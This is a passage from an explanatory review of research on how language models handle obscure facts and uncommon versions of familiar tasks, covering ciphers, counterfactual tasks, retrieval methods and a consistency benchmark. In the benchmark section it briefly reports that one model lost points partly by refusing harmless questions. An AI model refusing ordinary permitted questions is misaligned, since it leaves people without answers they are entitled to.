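The best models have encoded nearly all the facts in WikiProfile, yet Li found a close link between model size and scores on obscure facts. The main reason is probably that the two tests cover different parts of the tail. Even the least-visited pages in WikiProfile are Wikipedia articles, and the team deliberately chose facts that models were likely to have encoded. Li's hardest questions include founding years of minor museums and the work of computer scientists with few citations. Size seems to determine how rare the facts a model stores can be, and even the largest models have not stored the rarest facts in Li's test.

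The effect of reasoning on Li's test fits this account fairly well. Over 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning, Li found an average gain of 2.3 points, with the largest gains in tiers 3 and 4 and none in tier 7. But reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score in tier 6 from 16.5% to 46.4%, so some models have stored very obscure facts that they can't produce without reasoning.

Li's scores don't separate storage from recall, and larger models may do better at both. Running the encoding test on Li's questions about subjects with Wikipedia pages would show how much each contributes. Li's flat trend over time also suggests that newer training methods haven't greatly improved recall of obscure facts. This is a reason to be cautious about expecting large gains from better recall, though developers may not have trained for it yet.

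### Search as a remedy

A model with a search engine largely does not need to store rare facts to answer direct questions whose answers are on public pages. Search can supply a fact the model never stored or one it stored but cannot recall. In 2022, *When Not to Trust Language Models* studied how to decide, for each question, whether a model should look something up.

Search can also fail on rare names. Many systems use dense retrieval, in which a model turns questions and passages into vectors and looks for the closest match. An older method, BM25, looks for words that the question and passage share. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on the questions from the 2022 study. The table shows how often the answer appeared in the top ten passages.

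| Retriever | Rare subjects | Less common subjects | Common subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (shared words) | 62.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
| Contriever (vectors) | 52.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% |
| NV-Embed (vectors, larger model) | 55.0% | 63.5% | 89.9% |
| RPDR (Contriever with extra training) | 74.5% | 76.8% | 81.3% |

The newer retriever NV-Embed beat Contriever by 10 points on questions about common subjects but by less than 3 on questions about rare ones, where both did worse than BM25.

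RPDR trains Contriever on generated questions about less popular subjects. It keeps the questions that a second model can reconstruct from their vectors, on the theory that these are easier to learn. Training on randomly chosen questions of the same kind raised the score on rare subjects to 66.8%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from the extra training rather than the selection. The generated questions also resembled the test questions, and on another question set RPDR's lead over BM25 for rare subjects was only about 6 points. These scores may also be too high, because a passage can contain the right name without stating the fact.

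The system also has to decide when to search. In Xia and colleagues' experiments with words, models' stated confidence predicted whether they would succeed no better than chance. Disagreement among 20 sampled answers was a better predictor. A developer could use such disagreement to trigger a search, but the model would have to generate the extra answers.

Many rare facts also come up without anyone asking about them. A model writing a biography may include the wrong founding year for a college, and search will catch the mistake only if the system checks that detail. Calderon and colleagues add that stored knowledge makes answers faster and helps a model connect information across contexts. A tester who wants to know how a product performs should allow search, but the score then reflects both the model and the retriever. Testing the same questions without search shows how much the model can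 supply by itself.

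## Uncommon versions of familiar tasks

Models can also have trouble with uncommon forms of a procedure they usually carry out well. Researchers test this by keeping the logic of a task fixed and comparing forms that appear often in text with forms that appear rarely.

A shift cipher, for example, moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and starts again at "a" after "z". With a shift of 13, "oryx" becomes "belk", and with a shift of 2 it becomes "qtaz". People in online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide puzzle hints but seldom use a shift of 2. Anyone who knows the rule can decode both messages, so a model that decodes only the first has probably learned something narrower than the rule.

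### Rarity in the task, the input and the output

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of rarity. The task may be rare, the input text may be improbable, or the correct answer may be improbable. The table gives an example of each from the paper's tests of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

| What is rare | Test | Accuracy, common version | Accuracy, rare version |
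|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decode a normal sentence with a shift of 13 or of 2 | 51% | 2% |
| Output | Decode with a shift of 13 when the answer is a normal or a scrambled sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Input | Encode a normal or a scrambled sentence with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

The normal sentences came from a news site. To make less probable ones, the researchers replaced some words with unlikely words of the same length and then shuffled the word order. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

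They argue that because developers train these models mostly to predict the next word of internet text (autoregression), habits suited to that task should affect other tasks too, even those where probability is irrelevant. Rare versions of a task should therefore be harder for a model than common ones, but not necessarily impossible.

Bayes' rule shows why a rare output should matter:

P(output given input) is proportional to P(input given output) × P(output)

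GPT-4 decoded the made-up name "Annathon" as "Annabeth". Suppose a model decodes letters imperfectly, and the coded word fits "Annathon" with probability 0.9 and "Annabeth" with probability 0.1. If "Annabeth" is 20 times as common in ordinary text, the weights are 0.9 × 1 and 0.1 × 20, and the model gives the wrong name a probability of 69%. If the model decoded every letter with certainty, the probabilities would be 1 and 0, and the names' frequencies would make no difference. The effect of output rarity should therefore shrink as a model gets better at the procedure. McCoy and colleagues expected input rarity to matter less, because it affects a model only through lack of practice with particular words.

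### The cipher experiment and its controls

There are 25 possible shifts. For each one, McCoy and colleagues told the models which shift to use, showed them an example and asked them to decode 100 normal sentences. In C4, a large public collection of web text, the most common shifts are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 scored 82%, 76% and 51% on these, and less than 3% on each of the other 22. The older GPT-3.5 scored 21% on a shift of 13 and zero on all the rest.

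Difficulty can't easily explain this pattern. If larger shifts were harder because they take more counting, a shift of 2 would be easier than a shift of 3. Shifts of 1 and 3 also scored higher than 13, even though only 13 has the advantage that applying it twice restores the message, which makes every example of encoding an example of decoding too. Frequency doesn't fully explain the scores either, because 13 is by far the most common shift in C4, although GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix.

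The researchers also tested whether the models could spell, since models process text as tokens rather than individual letters. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 words correctly. In another test, the models formed acronyms from either the first or the second letters of the words in a list. The correct acronyms were the same in both versions. GPT-4 got 76% right with first letters and 3% with second letters.

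Sorting words in reverse alphabetical order might be harder than sorting them alphabetically for reasons unrelated to text frequency. So in the best control, the researchers also had the models sort numbers, for which ascending and descending order are both common.

| Items | Order | Mentions in C4 | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Alphabetical | 95,942 | 80% |
| Words | Reverse alphabetical | 629 | 32% |
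| Numbers | Ascending | 21,562 | 82% |
| Numbers | Descending | 31,378 | 80% |

Reversing the order hurt performance only where the reversed order was rare. People would probably show the same pattern more weakly, since most can count down from 20 more easily than they can recite the alphabet backwards. That difference also comes from practice, so "harder for anyone" and "rarer" are not always separate explanations for poor performance.

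### Counterfactual tasks

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested the same idea by changing an assumption that people normally leave unstated. Its 11 tasks included chess with the knights and bishops swapped, a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and addition in other number bases. In base 9, for instance, 48 + 35 is 84. The right-hand digits add up to thirteen, or one nine plus four, so you write 4 and carry 1.

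A model might fail such a task because it ignored the unusual instruction. To detect this, the researchers added an easier question that depends on the same instruction, such as which number follows 18 in base 9. A model that answers 20, rather than the base-10 answer of 19, has understood the base.

GPT-4 usually passed these checks but did substantially worse on the altered tasks than on the ordinary ones. In arithmetic, some models' scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Showing GPT-4 up to 16 worked additions narrowed the gap but did not close it.

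Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the altered tasks may be inherently harder. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. Their choice of bases helps separate this difficulty from the effect of frequency. Bases 9 and 11 are closest to 10, but bases 8 and 16 are much more common because programmers use them. All four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in 9 and 11, as we would expect if frequency affects performance.

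For most tasks, the models that did better on the ordinary version tended to do better on the altered one, so an average over ordinary tasks would usually have ranked these models correctly. A task about compass directions was an exception. GPT-4 had the best score with normal directions but lost the most when the researchers changed them, while Google's PaLM 2 scored lower at first and lost the least.

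### When familiarity removes a step

In another well-known test, models complete letter patterns in a scrambled alphabet. If "abc" changes to "abd", the same rule changes "ijk" to "ijl", but with a scrambled alphabet the model has to look up which letter comes next. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) gave such puzzles to both people and GPT models, with up to 20 letters moved, and checked that they could name a letter's neighbor in the new order. Testing people helps show whether the scrambled puzzles are much harder in general. In a 2024 study of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Lewis and Mitchell found that people did about equally well on both alphabets, while the models did worse on the scrambled ones.

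*Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) offers another explanation. To use a scrambled alphabet, a model has to work out each letter's position in it, and language models were bad at counting. When GPT-4 could write and run code to count, it reached roughly human accuracy. It could therefore find the pattern, and its earlier errors came from counting.

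This is a good defense of the model's ability to reason by analogy, but it doesn't remove the effect of rarity. Letters have positions in the normal alphabet too, and GPT-4 didn't need code to handle them, presumably because that order appeared so often in its training data. Wu and colleagues describe a similar case with melodies. To play a tune in a new key, a musician who knows it only in its usual key has to recall it and then transpose it, which takes two steps instead of one. Familiarity makes these tasks easier by removing a step, so a control that equalized the number of steps would remove part of the effect the test is meant to measure.

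A stronger control would change how often each version appears in training. Researchers could train two small models on an artificial task with two versions, making a different version common for each model, and see whether the performance gap reverses. Removing a rare sentence pattern from a training text is a similar control for grammar.

### What changed with o1

OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to work through a problem in a hidden chain of thought before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the earlier study with o1.

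The effect of task rarity shrank the most. On all five pairs of tasks, o1 scored about the same on the common and rare versions. It got 100% of first-letter acronyms right and 99.9% of second-letter ones, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4.

Scores this high could hide a remaining difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse order. When the answers to ciphers were improbable sentences, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12, although the two were about equal for normal sentences.

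Output rarity still had a large effect. On ciphers, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. That fits the Bayes' rule account if o1 still sometimes made decoding mistakes and filled the gaps with likely words.

The length of the hidden reasoning is a second measure of difficulty and, unlike accuracy, it isn't capped at 100%. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 used far more tokens for rare ciphers and second-letter acronyms than for the common versions, even though accuracy was nearly identical. For the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts were almost the same. A rare version of a task may therefore take a user more time and money without causing more errors.

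### Tests on newer models

The gap on the scrambled alphabet has since almost disappeared for at least one model. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 600 puzzles with neighboring letters and 600 with letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighboring letters | Letters two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
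| Kimi K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Long and colleagues didn't test the normal alphabet, but no score can exceed 100%, so scrambling can have lowered GPT-5.4's score by at most 0.8 points on the first set and 2.7 on the second. The missing comparison matters more for the other four models. GLM-5.3, for example, may have trouble with the scrambled order or with letter puzzles in general. The models also ran with different amounts of reasoning, and GPT-5.4 got only 89.3% on the easier set at low effort. People in an earlier study got 51.5% on the harder kind of puzzle.

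Simple lookup is another case where the gap is nearly gone. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) changed values in a database so they no longer matched what a model might remember, then asked the same questions about the original and altered versions. The comparison is fair because the altered version is no harder for a reader who relies only on the table.

| Model | Drop, reading one cell | Drop, second level | Drop, third level |
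|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.0 points | 10.1 points | 18.9 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −1.6 points | 6.3 points | 5.4 points |

The second and third levels require combining tables or longer reasoning. The percentages imply about 60 to 80 questions per level, so Gemini's drop on the third is only four questions. GPT-5.4 Mini's drop is too large to dismiss as a difference of a few questions. Both models are small and cheap and may not represent the strongest ones.

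Disguised puzzles still caused larger drops in accuracy in mid-2026. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compared famous probability puzzles with versions that had the same structure but a different story. Nearly all the classic puzzles were easy for every model, but accuracy fell by an average of over 20% on the disguised ones. Models that didn't reason step by step did worst. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant should switch doors after the host opens a losing one. One item changed the problem so that switching was the wrong choice, but several models still recommended it. Such items are designed to expose memorized answers, which could lead a person to make the same mistake.

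*Strategy-Induct* (2026) generates instructions that explain a strategy for the whole task. On ciphers, these instructions helped more with rare shifts than with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, possibly because they explain what to do at the end of the alphabet. Models thus seem to have the skills for rare shifts but don't always apply them without help.

The largest recent gap is in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems in Python and in five languages that programmers invented mostly as curiosities. The prompt included each language's documentation. For each language, the table gives the best result across the models and five prompting methods, and the number of public GitHub repositories labeled with its name.

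| Language | Repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The effects of rarity and difficulty are hard to separate here. Brainfuck has only eight commands, and a Whitespace program consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks, so human programmers find these languages hard too. Scores across the five languages don't follow the number of repositories. Befunge-98 has far fewer repositories than Brainfuck but a higher score, and Shakespeare has the fewest but scores higher than Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra chose languages that can all express the same algorithms, so a solution exists in each, but it may be harder to write in some than in others. The strongest model they tested was GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so later models may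 do much better.

Task rarity therefore no longer much affects how well a strong model follows short, explicit procedures when it reasons first. It may still matter for long tasks, for puzzles that resemble famous ones, and for models that answer immediately. These newer tests mostly change the task or its wording, so they provide little evidence about rare outputs, which still caused o1 a lot of trouble.

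### New proofs and old habits

Models of the same generation have helped to settle some of the most famous problems in mathematics. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) cites computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The models couldn't have memorized proofs that nobody had written, so they must do more than repeat familiar solutions. These results also make it unlikely that a strong model fails on an unusual cipher because it can't follow an abstract rule.

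A language model that finds new proofs could still be much less accurate on uncommon forms of a task than on common ones. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard any number of failed attempts, especially if a program checks them. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts will produce at least one proof 99.3% of the time. Tests of rarity instead compare the model's success rate per attempt on common and uncommon forms.

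The proof of a new theorem may use standard notation and combine known methods, so each line can look like ordinary mathematical writing even though the whole is new. By contrast, a task with a scrambled alphabet presents an easy problem in a form the model has hardly seen.

### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, tests whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. It has 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all. Some ask a model to count mugs in a picture, for example, and others to edit a string of letters. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question six times. If a model gave c correct answers to a question, the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct is

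C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. This gives 100% for six correct answers, 33% for five, 7% for four and zero for three or fewer. The family's score is the product of its four questions' scores, or the chance that all 16 answers are right. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right averages 96% but has a family score of only 33%.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 |
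|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (12th place) | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models average about 97% on one try and 86% when all 16 tries must be correct. If their mistakes were random, the second average would be only about 60%, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a few questions. Requiring 16 correct answers also magnifies differences between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try and 29.4 on all 16, partly because Claude refused to answer some harmless questions. But Gemini 4 Neon and GPT-6 Astra, which tie on one try, are only 2.4 points apart on all 16.

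The exam measures consistency rather than rarity. Repeating a question doesn't make it rarer, and the related questions change names, order or layout without regard to how often each version appears in text. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Only 8% resemble the failures in this section, in which a model accepts a false premise or gives the textbook answer to a riddle whose key detail has changed.

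The results by type of question do fit what happened with o1. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right on 55.1% of the arithmetic and rule-following families with low reasoning effort, and on 97.5% with high effort. On pictures, more reasoning raised its score by only 3 points.

The researchers kept a question only if at least one model from an earlier group had failed it at least once in four tries. This filter favors questions that models find hard. If the group had five models, a question that each answered correctly 98% of the time would have a 33% chance of producing a failure in 20 tries, while one that each answered correctly 99.9% of the time would have a 2% chance. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of reliability on easy questions in general. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so the filter didn't target those models' own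 mistakes, but they may share weaknesses with earlier models.

Kelly and colleagues also checked that the questions were easy for people. They had four people try the original question in each family and kept only families where at least three succeeded. On the remaining questions, people were right 90.8% of the time without calculators or other tools. They answered each question only once, so there is no human score to compare with the 86%. People and models tended to struggle with different types of question (the correlation between their accuracies across 19 types was −0.64), so questions that are hard for everyone don't explain these models' mistakes.

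Part of the exam could test rarity if it paired each altered riddle with the original. The two versions would need to be similar in length and difficulty for people who had heard neither. If a model then solved the original every time but the altered version less often, the difference would show the effect of a familiar form. Repeated tries would help separate that effect from occasional mistakes.
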